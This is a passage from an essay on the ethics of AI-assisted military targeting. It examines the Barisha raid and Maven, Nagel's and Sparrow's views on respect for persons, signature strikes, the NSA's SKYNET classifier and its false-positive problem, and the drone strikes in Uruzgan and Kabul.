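The pilot thought he saw secondary explosions, which would have meant weapons on board. The men ran, and US forces fired at them again. Barakat told NPR that he was carrying a wounded friend across his chest and had reached the side of the road when this second attack came. The strikes killed both cousins and blew off Barakat's right hand.

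General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". The 2020 inquiry likewise concluded that the men were combatants who had ignored warnings. Those warnings included two volleys near the village at the start of the raid, meant to keep civilians indoors. Barakat says he and his friends never saw them. Majida Qurmo, the widow of one of the dead men, told NPR (2020) that the inquiry was "an investigation of lies".

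Parts of the military's case have since weakened. An official wrote in a 2020 email that nobody had fired from the van, contrary to initial reports. The investigators could not establish what the explosion was. One analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining, if the intelligence supported it, why the men counted as "unlawful enemy belligerents". Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, later found no record that anyone had written it. Nobody from the inquiry appears to have contacted Barakat. His lawyers have receipts showing that he was transporting olives in the days before the strike. The receipts do not prove that the men were civilians, but the military has offered no evidence that they were not, beyond what its troops thought they saw that night.

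Central Command rejected the claim as not credible, then opened a second review after NPR's reporting. It promised a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi* (2024). Shabibi reports that Central Command never released the results.

There is even less evidence about the software, all of it from Manson's book. NPR's account of the 2020 inquiry does not mention Maven. Both accounts could be true, since troops could have begun to watch the van after the software flagged it. But the military has not disclosed what appeared on the screen, how long before the strike it appeared, or what anyone told the commander about it.

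### What a detection contained

Maven began with computer vision, software that finds objects in images and labels them. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson recalls that its first models had learned to recognise things like bridal veils and the tiers of wedding cakes. On military footage they mislabelled trees as people and a cloud as a school bus. According to Lawfare's review of her book, one group of special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They gradually accepted it, partly because an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes during a live raid whom no human screener had seen. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong. The technology improved during 2018, but nobody has published an error rate for the night of the Barisha raid.

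Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the officer in charge, Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack it. That idea became the Maven Smart System, which US forces have used in the 2026 war on Iran.

The same kind of detection can also save people. Manson tells Texas Public Radio about a strike that US forces called off because a farmer was walking across the field. The people watching took about 40 seconds to notice him, while the software had spotted him very quickly. A faster warning is worth having, but the software only detected people and vehicles. Someone has to care whether the farmer dies before his presence is a reason to hold fire, and has to form a view of who is in a vehicle before its presence is a reason to shoot.

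### Nagel on hostility between persons

The demand that an attacker address the victim as a person comes from *War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote during the Vietnam War. The paper contrasts two ways of judging an act of war. A utilitarian considers the act's results, while an absolutist considers what one is doing to somebody and holds that there are things one may not do to people whatever the benefits. Nagel gives a qualified defence of absolutism, and he needs to explain how someone can permit killing in war and still claim to treat the enemy as a person.

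His explanation is that hostility is a relation between persons and must fit the person it is directed at. An attacker must justify the attack "in terms of something about that person". The attack must be "aimed at him as a subject", meaning that it expresses an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and that he could recognise himself as its object.

This requires less intimacy than it seems to. Nagel's main example is a soldier who turns a machine gun on a man throwing grenades at his position. The soldier doesn't know the man's name and need not hate him, but he is responding directly to what the man is doing. If he instead shot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him, he would be using them as a means, even if this let him capture the man alive. The target's guilt doesn't matter either. Nagel thinks that one may kill a regretful conscript who is driving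 a tank towards one's lines, because he is dangerous, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the war from home and is harmless.

When an attack responds to nothing about the victim, Nagel says it becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". The attacker may be "merely using the easiest available path to some desired goal". Nagel tentatively suggests testing for this by asking whether the attacker could offer his justification to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet can say "It's either you or me", but nobody could have told the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government a reason to surrender.

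### Sparrow's two readings of a robot attack

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies this to machines. He begins with the natural thought that when an autonomous weapon chooses to attack, the relation Nagel requires is missing, because in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

Sparrow then questions this thought because it treats the robot as the killer, when the robot may be only a tool that one person uses to kill another. In that case, the relation holds between the officer who authorises the weapon's release and the people that officer intends to kill. It does not matter that the officer can't say who they are, since an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away can't either. But he adds that the more a machine's advocates praise it for making complex decisions by itself, the harder it is to believe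 that the officer's intention reaches the victim through it.

Sparrow instead bases his own case for a ban on the fact that most people think sending a robot to kill a human being expresses disrespect. He admits that this case depends on social convention and is therefore weaker than critics of the weapons might like.

Decision support looks better than an autonomous weapon on either reading. C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who works on military ethics at the US Army War College, reaches roughly this conclusion in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* (The Strategy Bridge). He writes that people who act on a system's output maintain respect for those affected. But he also thinks a machine that takes over some of the decision-making comes between them, even if it doesn't break their relation.

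### Did anyone address the men in the van?

If the military's account of the commander's motive is true, the attack on the van meets much of Nagel's standard. There had just been fighting at the junction, and a vehicle was heading for American soldiers in the dark. Only people have "hostile intent", so a commander who believed that the men were coming to attack his troops fired for a reason that concerned them, as the machine-gunner does. He could have given Barakat that reason, which was about Barakat himself even though, on Barakat's account, it was mistaken.

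The warning shots are the best evidence that somebody thought of the men in the van as people, because a warning makes sense only if someone can understand it and turn round. The military's later defence also depends on how the men supposedly responded. But two or three seconds gave them almost no chance to respond, so the troops warned the driver in form only and then fired as if he had answered. This failure was human, and if the software did find the van before people would have, the troops had extra time for a proper warning and did not use it.

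The public facts also fit a less favourable reconstruction. The commander is absorbed in the raid, the software marks a moving vehicle near his men, and he wants it gone. His reason then concerns the vehicle's position and not the people inside, so it would apply equally to an empty truck rolling downhill. This is close to Nagel's easiest available path. A human authorised the strike in both versions, so we cannot tell from the authorisation which one happened.

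The second attack is harder to defend on either version. Once the men were out of the van and running, any reason to fire had to concern them directly. The pilot's belief that the van had carried weapons was such a reason. But if Barakat was carrying a wounded man, that counted against firing, and the public record does not show whether the crew saw it.

Barakat has said that he was too terrified to understand what was striking them. Nagel's requirement that the victim be able to recognise himself as the target therefore seems impossible to meet in this case and in others. Pfaff grants that an Islamic State fighter would have no idea whether a human or a machine process had produced the bomb that hit him, and he quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who finds no tradition in war of granting enemies a dignified death. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, is also sceptical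 of the dignity argument, but makes a point its defenders can use, which is that one can violate a partner's dignity by cheating even if the partner never finds out. If that is right, whether an attack addresses the victim as a person should depend on what motivates the attacker, not on what the victim notices.

### Artillery, mines and bombing

Even with that concession, much ordinary warfare seems to fail Nagel's standard. A gun crew fires at a grid reference several miles away. The crew of a high-altitude bomber sees buildings at most, and whoever lays a mine may be asleep when it kills someone. Jenkins and Purves's *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow under the same title, holds that the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory and so cannot justify a moral difference. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker,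 Purves and Jenkins, asks whether such worries are distinct from those about long-distance weapons that humans guide. The comparison is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Nagel. If the standard is strict, it condemns much of what armies do lawfully. If it is loose enough to permit artillery, it may also permit the attack on the van, and AI has added nothing new.

One can consistently accept the wider condemnation, since a wrong is still a wrong even if armies have been committing it for a century. Nagel accepts much of it, objecting to the bombing of Hiroshima and to attacks on Vietnamese villages where perhaps twenty people in a hundred were guerrillas. But his standard condemns less than the objection assumes. It requires an attack to be directed at the threat, which attackers can do without seeing anyone's face. Gunners who shell the battery that is shelling them meet this standard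 as clearly as the man with the machine gun. Mines meet it far less well, because the person who lays one has no view about whoever steps on it. Accepting the wider condemnation is of little use to campaigners who want to ban machines alone.

A defender of artillery can instead argue, as Sparrow's second reading does, that the commander addresses the people under fire through his intention. The officer who orders fire on a battery means to stop the people working the guns. This sounds right, but like the claim that Lavender's commanders had weighed the decision in advance, it works just as well for an autonomous weapon. It also makes whether the people are addressed depend on what the officer intends. An officer who wants to stop the men attacking his soldiers has an intention about those men, but if he wants to hit whatever the software marks next, his intention is about the software's output,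 whoever happens to be there.

Pfaff would defend the second officer with a principle from the political theorist Arthur Applbaum. If a rule sometimes benefits a person and never makes him worse off, those who follow it can claim to act for his sake. On this principle, if AI makes targeting more precise, an army that relies on it shows respect to the people it might hit, even with a machine between them.

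Shabibi examined whether AI did make targeting more precise in Somalia. Maven reached the Baledogle air base there in December 2017, after its developers had trained models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. The rise does not show that Maven caused the harm, because an air campaign can change in many ways at once and the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, at least for Iraq and Syria. Still, Shabibi's findings do not support Pfaff's premise in one of the first places where the US military used the system.

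Barakat's case is a problem for the principle. If human observers really had missed the van, then without the software he might have got home, though he might also have met the soldiers at closer range. The farmer's gain from the same technology does not mean it was used for Barakat's sake.

The most promising reply distinguishes attacks on positions from attacks on selected persons. An officer who shells a trench line claims that the enemy is fighting from that place, but doesn't pick anyone out. Someone who selects one van on a road makes a claim, at least implicitly, about the people in it, and so needs a reason that concerns them. A tank is more like the trench, because being in a tank shows what a person is doing there, while being in an ordinary panel van does not. The label "vehicle" alone therefore doesn't give the commander or the crew enough reason to fire.

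Awkwardly, this reply seems to hold an officer who flattens a village to a lower standard than one who hits a single van. The distinction doesn't permit flattening the village, since the rules against indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks forbid that anyway. But it also does nothing for the soldier in the trench, who dies without anyone having thought about him in particular. It only explains why selecting someone requires reasons about him that shelling his position does not.

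### If the men had been fighters

Barisha is a confusing example because the mistake, if it was one, is so much worse than any failure to address the person inside as a person. We can separate the two problems by varying who was in the van and why the commander fired.

| Men in the van | Why the commander fires | Mistaken identity? | Address missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers | He believes they are coming to attack his troops | Yes | No |
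| Labourers | The software marked a vehicle, and he fires at whatever it marks | Yes | Yes |
| Fighters on their way to attack | He believes they are coming to attack his troops | No | No |
| Fighters on their way to attack | The software marked a vehicle, and he fires at whatever it marks | No | Yes |

If Barakat and the military are both telling the truth, the commander in the real case did address the men but was mistaken about them. Better identification would have saved them. More respect for their standing might also have saved them if it had led the troops to warn them earlier, but the warning would have worked by correcting the mistake.

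The real test of the dignity objection is whether it holds for fighters who die because the software marked their van, since they are lawful targets and the strike hits nobody else. They could complain only that nothing about them played any part in the decision, and that the commander would have killed three olive workers just as readily. A sceptic will answer that only the olive workers could make this complaint. On that view, addressing targets as people is a precaution against killing the wrong ones, and fighters lose nothing when an army skips it.

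Under Nagel's test, the fighters have a further complaint. A commander who believed they were attacking can tell them that it was them or his soldiers, but one who fired at a mark on a screen can't honestly say this, although it was true, because it was not why he killed them. That seems a real wrong, but a small one compared with the death of a labourer, and someone who doesn't share Nagel's view of hostility may not see it as a wrong at all.

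Barakat is alive, so somebody could still offer him a justification. In 2024 he told NPR that "no one has acknowledged it for five years". Saxon's point that armies owe their enemies no explanation does not settle Barakat's case, because Barakat says he was never an enemy. The military classified him as one without speaking to him, and it has not published the review that was supposed to decide whether he was one.

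## Signature strikes and SKYNET: people selected by profile

US troops at Barisha judged Barakat and his friends by how their van moved, without knowing who they were. The United States had been choosing targets in much the same way in Pakistan since at least 2008, and later did so in Yemen. In a signature strike, the attackers choose a person because his behaviour fits a pattern, and they may not know his name. People took part in every one of these attacks, so if a human decision were enough to make the grounds for a killing individual, signature strikes should have had individual grounds.

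The alternative is a "personality strike" on a man the attackers have already identified, such as the 2011 strike in Yemen that killed the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller explained the difference in a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), and said that signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of American drone attacks. His *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) cites a Reuters report on the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8 percent were leaders or organisers prominent enough for the United States to have known beforehand who they were.

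### What counted as a signature

The Obama administration never spoke publicly about signature strikes, so outsiders know the signatures mainly from remarks by officials, most of them anonymous. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects these remarks. Some of the reported signatures, such as assembling a car bomb, are hard to explain innocently. Others include travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, "consorting with known militants", and being in a large group of armed men. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials joked that when the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks, it thought they were a terrorist training camp.

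Officials also said the intelligence was thorough and included days of drone surveillance. One told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2010 that the targets' actions over time had made the threat obvious. The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter and required signs of a plot against Americans, although some strikes there seem to have hit local militants.

The *New York Times* reported that the administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths (quoted by Heller in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes*, 2012). In a 2013 policy document, quoted in Common Dreams' *Does New 'Drone Rulebook' Show Obama 'Overstated' Reform?* (2013), the administration denied that all such men near a target were deemed combatants. Both could be accurate, because the document covered whom US forces may attack and the newspaper described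 how officials counted the dead. But an army that counts dead men as combatants by default will seldom find out that its signatures are wrong.

### Heller's two tests

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, argues that some signature strikes clearly comply with the law of war and others violate it. In the lecture, he asked whether the behaviour in each signature, if real, would make someone a lawful target, and whether the attackers had enough evidence that this person was behaving that way. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both questions is yes.

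| Signature | Heller's assessment |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate, but merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate, but if the compound is mainly civilian, only while fighters use it for military purposes |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends: guiding fighters or bringing them ammunition during hostilities counts, but recruiting, financing, feeding or housing them does not |
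| Being a military-age man in an area of known terrorist activity | Never adequate |
| Consorting with known militants | Never adequate |
| Travelling by truck in an armed group through territory al-Qaeda controls | Never adequate |

These are his conclusions under the law of war. Where there is no armed conflict, human rights law applies, and he thinks it would forbid most of the strikes that the law of war allows.

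Heller's tests show that an attacker can have individual grounds without knowing the target's name. A drone crew that watches a man build a car bomb may not know who he is, but they have a reason to attack him that does not apply to his neighbours. The profile "a male between the ages of 20 and 40" applies to every neighbour of that age and sex. A name does not guarantee individual grounds either, since an agency can put a named man on a list just for knowing certain people.

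A signature can also be adequate for targeting a place but leave the attackers knowing too little about the people in it. The security scholar Scott Englund recounts that in January 2015 a US strike on unidentified people at an al-Qaeda compound also killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Heller considers this kind of compound a lawful target, but the hostages had done nothing that made them targets.

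### Seven known couriers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, used machine learning to try to find suspects by profile in a programme called SKYNET. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of slides about it. The more detailed set, dated June 2012 and published as NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), describes a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts wanted to know whether they could use a handful of known couriers to find other people who "behave similarly".

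They used metadata, which records when, where and with whom someone uses a phone but not what anyone says. Their data covered about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) seen in Pakistan. They calculated about 80 features for each one, including how many calls it received each day and how much its user travelled. The other set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists behaviours the NSA considered suspicious, such as often swapping SIM cards, only receiving calls, often switching the phone off, and making overnight trips.

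The analysts had only seven known couriers to learn from. To test the method, they left one out, trained the software on the other six and a sample of ordinary Pakistanis, and checked how high the omitted courier scored compared with 100,000 randomly chosen selectors. They repeated this for each of the seven. The analysts assumed that the people in the comparison group were innocent, but, as with Lavender, nobody had confirmed it.

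The analysts first averaged the known couriers' features and looked for people close to the average. This worked badly. To catch half the couriers, the software also had to flag at least 20 percent of everyone else. They then tried a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees into a score. Each tree sorts people through a series of questions about their features. The new method cut the false-alarm rate to 0.18 percent, "if we're allowed to miss half of them [the couriers]". For more training examples, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the selectors with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent, or about 8 in 100,000, but the results got slightly worse on another measure, which reflects how near the top of the ranking the hidden couriers came.

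These results are weaker than they look. With only seven couriers, the true share of couriers the software would miss could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. The additional examples also trained the software on the analysts' own idea of how a courier travels.

When the analysts ran the software on all 55 million selectors, 21 of the 500 with the highest scores were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one. The analysts reasonably took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", but being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier, and the slides don't show what the other 479 were.

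### A good classifier and a list of innocent people

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means that the software flags 0.1 percent of innocent people. This is easily confused with the share of flagged people who are innocent, which can be much higher. In an invented example, a region has a million phone users, 100 of whom are couriers, and a classifier flags half the couriers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 50 couriers and about 1,000 other people, so about 95 percent of the people it flags are innocent.

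| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,050 | about 998,950 |

About 95 percent of the people on the list are innocent, even though the classifier correctly keeps 99.9 percent of innocent people off it, because couriers are so rare that a tiny share of everyone else outnumbers them. At SKYNET's best reported false positive rate, 0.008 percent, the list would still contain more innocent people than couriers, about 80 to 50.

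The classifier is still useful for deciding whom to investigate. A flag raises the chance that someone is a courier from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 21, which is far too low to justify killing him. If analysts then separately checked the flagged people, cleared 95 percent of the innocent ones and kept every courier, they would be left with about 100 names, half of them innocent.

The check has to use different information from the profile, because an analyst who looks at the same trips and agrees that they resemble a courier's will clear almost nobody. Heller pointed out in his lecture that confirming some signatures requires intercepted communications and human sources over a period of time. He thought the United States was unlikely to make that effort for low-level militants, and unlikely to have such sources in Pakistan's tribal areas, where many of the most controversial strikes took place.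 The people who most needed an independent check were therefore unlikely to get one.

### Ahmad Zaidan

The analysts illustrated their results with the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. They labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015). He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and files from bin Laden's house in Pakistan indicate that al-Qaeda dealt with him as a journalist.

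Zaidan already had a number on a US terrorism watch list, so the suspicion probably arose before the software flagged him, and the slides give no evidence for it. The software seems to have been right that he travelled and used his phone somewhat as couriers did. A reporter who meets al-Qaeda's leaders and a courier who carries their messages may take the same roads and be equally careful with their phones. They travel for different reasons, which the metadata did not include.

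No source shows that a SKYNET score directly triggered a strike. In the second set of slides, a "human in the loop" evaluates the software's travel reports and sets priorities, but the NSA refused to tell The Intercept how it used the results. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing this program. The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece about a strike in Yemen, infers that a human "almost certainly" fired on software's recommendation. The courts have not settled the matter. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that a judge dismissed a case brought by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who believed that the US was trying to kill him, after the government invoked state secrets.

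### Digital dehumanisation

Campaigners against autonomous weapons think the problem begins before anyone fires, when software turns a person into data. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) defines digital dehumanisation as reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions that harm them. The campaign places weapons at the extreme end of a scale that also includes automated exam grades, loan refusals and welfare-fraud alerts. In the campaign's view, an autonomous weapon senses weight, heat or movement but does not see a human being.

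Maya Brehm had developed the argument in more detail in a 2019 policy note for the British organisation Article 36. Like Asaro, Brehm thinks that applying the law of war takes human judgement, and she doubts that sensors can measure membership of an armed group. Detecting a gun would not be enough, even together with someone's clothes, gestures and location. She also worries about the burden of proof. Under the law, attackers must presume in cases of doubt that a person is protected, but an army that clears a zone for its machines may come to expect anyone still inside to show that they are not a target. The reported practice of counting dead men as combatants until proved innocent reverses the presumption in the same way.

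Both organisations were writing about weapons that attack without human approval, so someone could defend decision support by saying that the argument does not apply to it. Brehm anticipates part of this reply. She notes that people intervene before and during every drone attack, but still uses signature strikes as an example because the categories were bad whoever applied them. If "military-age male" is a poor proxy for "fighter", it is still a poor proxy when an officer uses it.

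The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou reached a similar conclusion about drones in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013). He describes how analysts build up a "pattern of life" from someone's movements, meetings and calls, representing the person as lines on a map and links in a network. They treat a departure from the usual pattern, or a resemblance to a suspicious one, as a sign of what the person is about to do. For Chamayou, the step that needs justifying is turning a collection of probable signs into a legitimate target. *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), a post on the geographer's blog Geographical Imaginations, compares the technique to a weaponised form of time-geography, the Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand's method of drawing people's daily lives as paths through space and time.

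Chamayou's account fits Zaidan's case better than the campaigners' account does. Analysts had his name, photograph and employer, so he was hardly an anonymous data point, but they still presented his travel as a sign of what they already believed about him.

### Evidence about a person, or a score in his place

Stop Killer Robots concedes that turning information about people into data is "not always problematic". It has to, because phone records can show that a suspect was somewhere else, and an army that refused to look at them would not be respecting his dignity. The objection therefore depends on a distinction between using data as evidence about a person and letting a score stand in for the person.

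An analyst who treats a high score as evidence asks what the man could be doing that would explain it, looks for the answer, and drops him if the explanation is innocent. When the score stands in for the man, a high enough number is itself the reason to act. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the approver would do if he learned that the man was a journalist. The score was evidence if he would reconsider the strike, but it stood in for the man if the approver had no way of finding out or if knowing would have made no difference.

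By this test, software can contribute to an individualised determination, as when a SKYNET score is used to start an investigation. A drone crew fails the test, even without software, if it attacks a group because they are men of fighting age in a particular valley.

Inaccuracy explains much of what is wrong with scores that stand in for people, but not all of it. A sceptic could argue that we dislike these scores only because they miss facts that would clear someone, so a score that was almost never wrong would wrong almost nobody. In the invented region, inaccuracy is by far the most important complaint, since 1,000 of the 1,050 flagged people are innocent. But suppose an army mistakenly kills two innocent men, one because officers studied the evidence about him and misread it, and the other simply because he scored above a threshold. The error wrongs both men, but the second has the further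 complaint that nobody tried to find out whether he had done anything.

### Is a uniform a profile?

Armies selected people by profile long before they had computers. A rifleman who shoots at an enemy uniform may know nothing else about the man wearing it, and the law of war lets him shoot even if that man is asleep or cooking. One reply to the dignity objection is therefore that every battle between regular armies insults dignity if selecting people by profile does.

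The law extends status-based targeting beyond people in uniform. The international lawyer Gloria Gaggioli (2018) writes that, on the prevailing view, an attacker may kill members of an organised armed group because they are members, without proving that each is taking part in the fighting. A minority of scholars would allow attacks on them only while they take part. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, explains that the Red Cross defines membership more narrowly, so that a person loses civilian protection by taking on a continuous combat function in the group. None of these positions requires the attacker to consider whether a particular fighter deserves to die.

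The reply therefore defeats any version of the objection that demands a personal case against each soldier, but it does not answer the more modest demand that arose with Lavender, that somebody establish whether this person is a member. *Targeted Warfare* (Pildes 2013) describes the "individuation of enemy responsibility" as a fundamental transformation in the use of force. When the enemy wears no uniform, an army has to work out person by person who is a member, which a uniform would otherwise show.

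A soldier wears a uniform partly to show others that he belongs to an armed force. A high score means only that someone resembles people whom the software's developers believed to be members. The soldier also knows the danger his uniform exposes him to and can surrender while wearing it, and civilians who want to be safe know not to put one on. Nobody in Peshawar could have known that switching off a phone or staying overnight in Lahore might count against them. Brehm similarly contrasts insignia with traits such as sex, which a person cannot easily change and which are especially hard to justify as grounds for attack.

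Choice is the weaker half of this contrast. A conscript may have put on his uniform to avoid prison and may face a firing squad if he takes it off, while many couriers presumably chose their work. But unlike a person with a hidden score, the conscript knows how the enemy will see him and can act on that knowledge, even if his options are bad.

Clothing can also be a profile in the bad sense. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes Colin Powell's memoir on how helicopter crews in the Vietnam War treated peasants in black pajamas. If one looked suspicious, the crew fired in front of him, and if he moved, they took it as evidence of hostile intent. The pajamas were visible and he had chosen to wear them, but he wore them as ordinary farmers' clothes, not to show that he was a fighter.

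Defenders of hidden profiles make two points that are right about couriers. First, fighters who dress as civilians have given up the public sign that would protect everyone else, so they can't complain if the enemy looks for other signs. Second, couriers would change their habits if the NSA published the features it looks for. Neither point applies to a trader who makes the same trips, since he hid nothing and has no uniform to wear.

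They also justify secrecy only about evidence. An army can keep its methods of detection secret and still say publicly what it is trying to detect, just as police can conceal an informant without concealing the criminal law. The United States classified the signatures themselves. On Heller's reading of the law, giving a fighter a meal or a bed does not make someone a lawful target, but a villager in Waziristan could not know whether the people watching him agreed.

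## Uruzgan and Kabul: what hours of watching did and did not give drone crews

In two American strikes in Afghanistan, people watched for hours and then killed civilians. These strikes help show whether longer observation makes a difference. Officials who defended signature strikes said that drones had often watched the targets for days. If the trouble with Lavender's reviewers was that they spent twenty seconds on each man, hours of attention might be a remedy, because a crew that has watched people drive, repair their cars and pray seems much better placed to treat their standing as a limit on what it may do to them.

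### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At about 3am, American special forces and Afghan troops landed at Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather, and a gunship overhead spotted vehicles driving south towards them. A Predator drone, flown by a crew in Nevada, took over the watch. Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, says the crew watched for almost four hours. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, say the military as a whole tracked the convoy for more than four. At 8:46am two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban persecuted, and they had been travelling together in the dark for safety.

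The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, using the transcript of the crew's conversation and the US investigation's interviews. The pilot reported by radio to an air controller beside the ground force commander at Khod. Another crew member exchanged typed messages with "screeners", video analysts in Florida.

At 5:36am the screeners wrote that they could see at least one child near a vehicle, and then that the child was helping to load it. The sensor operator, who ran the camera, swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot said that helping the men made the child guilty, and complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. He passed the message on as "two possible children". Minutes later the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of a truck and, without consulting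 the screeners, reported a potential use of human shields. By about 7:30 the reports described one adolescent instead of children. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

Soon after 6:15 the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer. In the condensed transcript that Harper's (2017) printed, the pilot counts eighteen "military-aged males", someone notices what look like blankets, and the sensor operator realises they are praying. The crew were right about the prayer but took it as a sign of the Taliban, although any observant Muslim might have stopped to pray. One of the women in the convoy later said that men and women had both got out to pray. Nobody watching spotted the women, and more than an hour later the screeners still reported 21 men of military age and no females.

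Shortly before 7am, two fighter jets flew over and the convoy turned west. The crew thought it might be trying to outflank the Americans. The screeners wrote that it was too far away for that and seemed to be leaving, but the pilot never passed this on to the controller. He later said he had made the safest assumption for the soldiers on the ground. The investigators measured the convoy at about 5.5 kilometres from the soldiers when the watch began and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters attacked. They asked the controller whether the passengers could have done anything to prevent the strike, and he said they could have travelled north.

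Gregory compares the crew to people adding subtitles to a silent film. Others who watched the same video interpreted it differently. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer in Kandahar, reached his operations centre shortly after 8am, read the message logs and asked how far away the convoy was. He told his commander that he saw no hostile act or intent. He also reasoned that if the screeners could make out a child on such poor video, the child must be fairly young. The officers in Kandahar agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

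The ground force commander knew nothing of this plan. He had decided that the convoy was completing an encirclement of his men, and he had the authority to order the attack himself. He says he informed Kandahar beforehand, but the investigators found no record of it, and the officer on duty there said he would have stopped the strike if he had known.

Colonel Gus Benton, a more senior officer in command at Bagram, made things worse. He walked into his operations centre asking "Have we dropped?" and pressed Kandahar for a strike because he mistakenly thought the vehicles were moving towards Khod. An icon in the corner of the picture showed they were moving away from it, and he later admitted that he had missed it. As the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* notes, drone video can prompt commanders to decide before they fully understand what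 they are seeing.

Counts of the dead still differ. Most early reports gave 27, and some estimates reached 33. Holder gives the military's figure as up to 16, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) puts it at up to 23. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* gives a range of 15 to 23 dead, including two boys under five.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, credited the ground commander with "tactical patience", according to the summary released through DVIDS, the US military's media service. McHale blamed the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless, and the command posts for failing to analyse the situation. He recommended that the military drop the term "military-age male" because it implied that every adult man was a combatant. The Air Force carried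 out a second investigation and concluded that McHale had exaggerated the crew's part in the disaster.

Holder likewise warns against reading too much into the transcript. It records everything the crew said and heard, but almost nothing of what anyone else was discussing. The crew had looked forward to a strike for hours and still seemed surprised when the decision came. So their words are good evidence of how they watched, but only weak evidence of why the ground commander gave the order.

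### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Days after an attack killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US strike cell followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American food aid organisation. A drone strike then killed him and nine members of his family. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* lists their names and ages. Seven were children, and the youngest, Hayat, was two.

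The military at first called this a "righteous strike" on the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. It admitted its mistake on 17 September, after the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and CNN had investigated (Gnych and Purkiss, 2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a review based on interviews with 29 people. His full report is classified (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021), so the public has only a one-page summary and what he told reporters.

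Said found no violation of law. He thought the strike cell's initial interest in the car was reasonable because intelligence had linked a Corolla to particular places, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said the cell then fell into confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Said also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, which the people conducting the strike had not seen, Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. He said Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground force commander, made the final decision, according to The Washington Times (2021).

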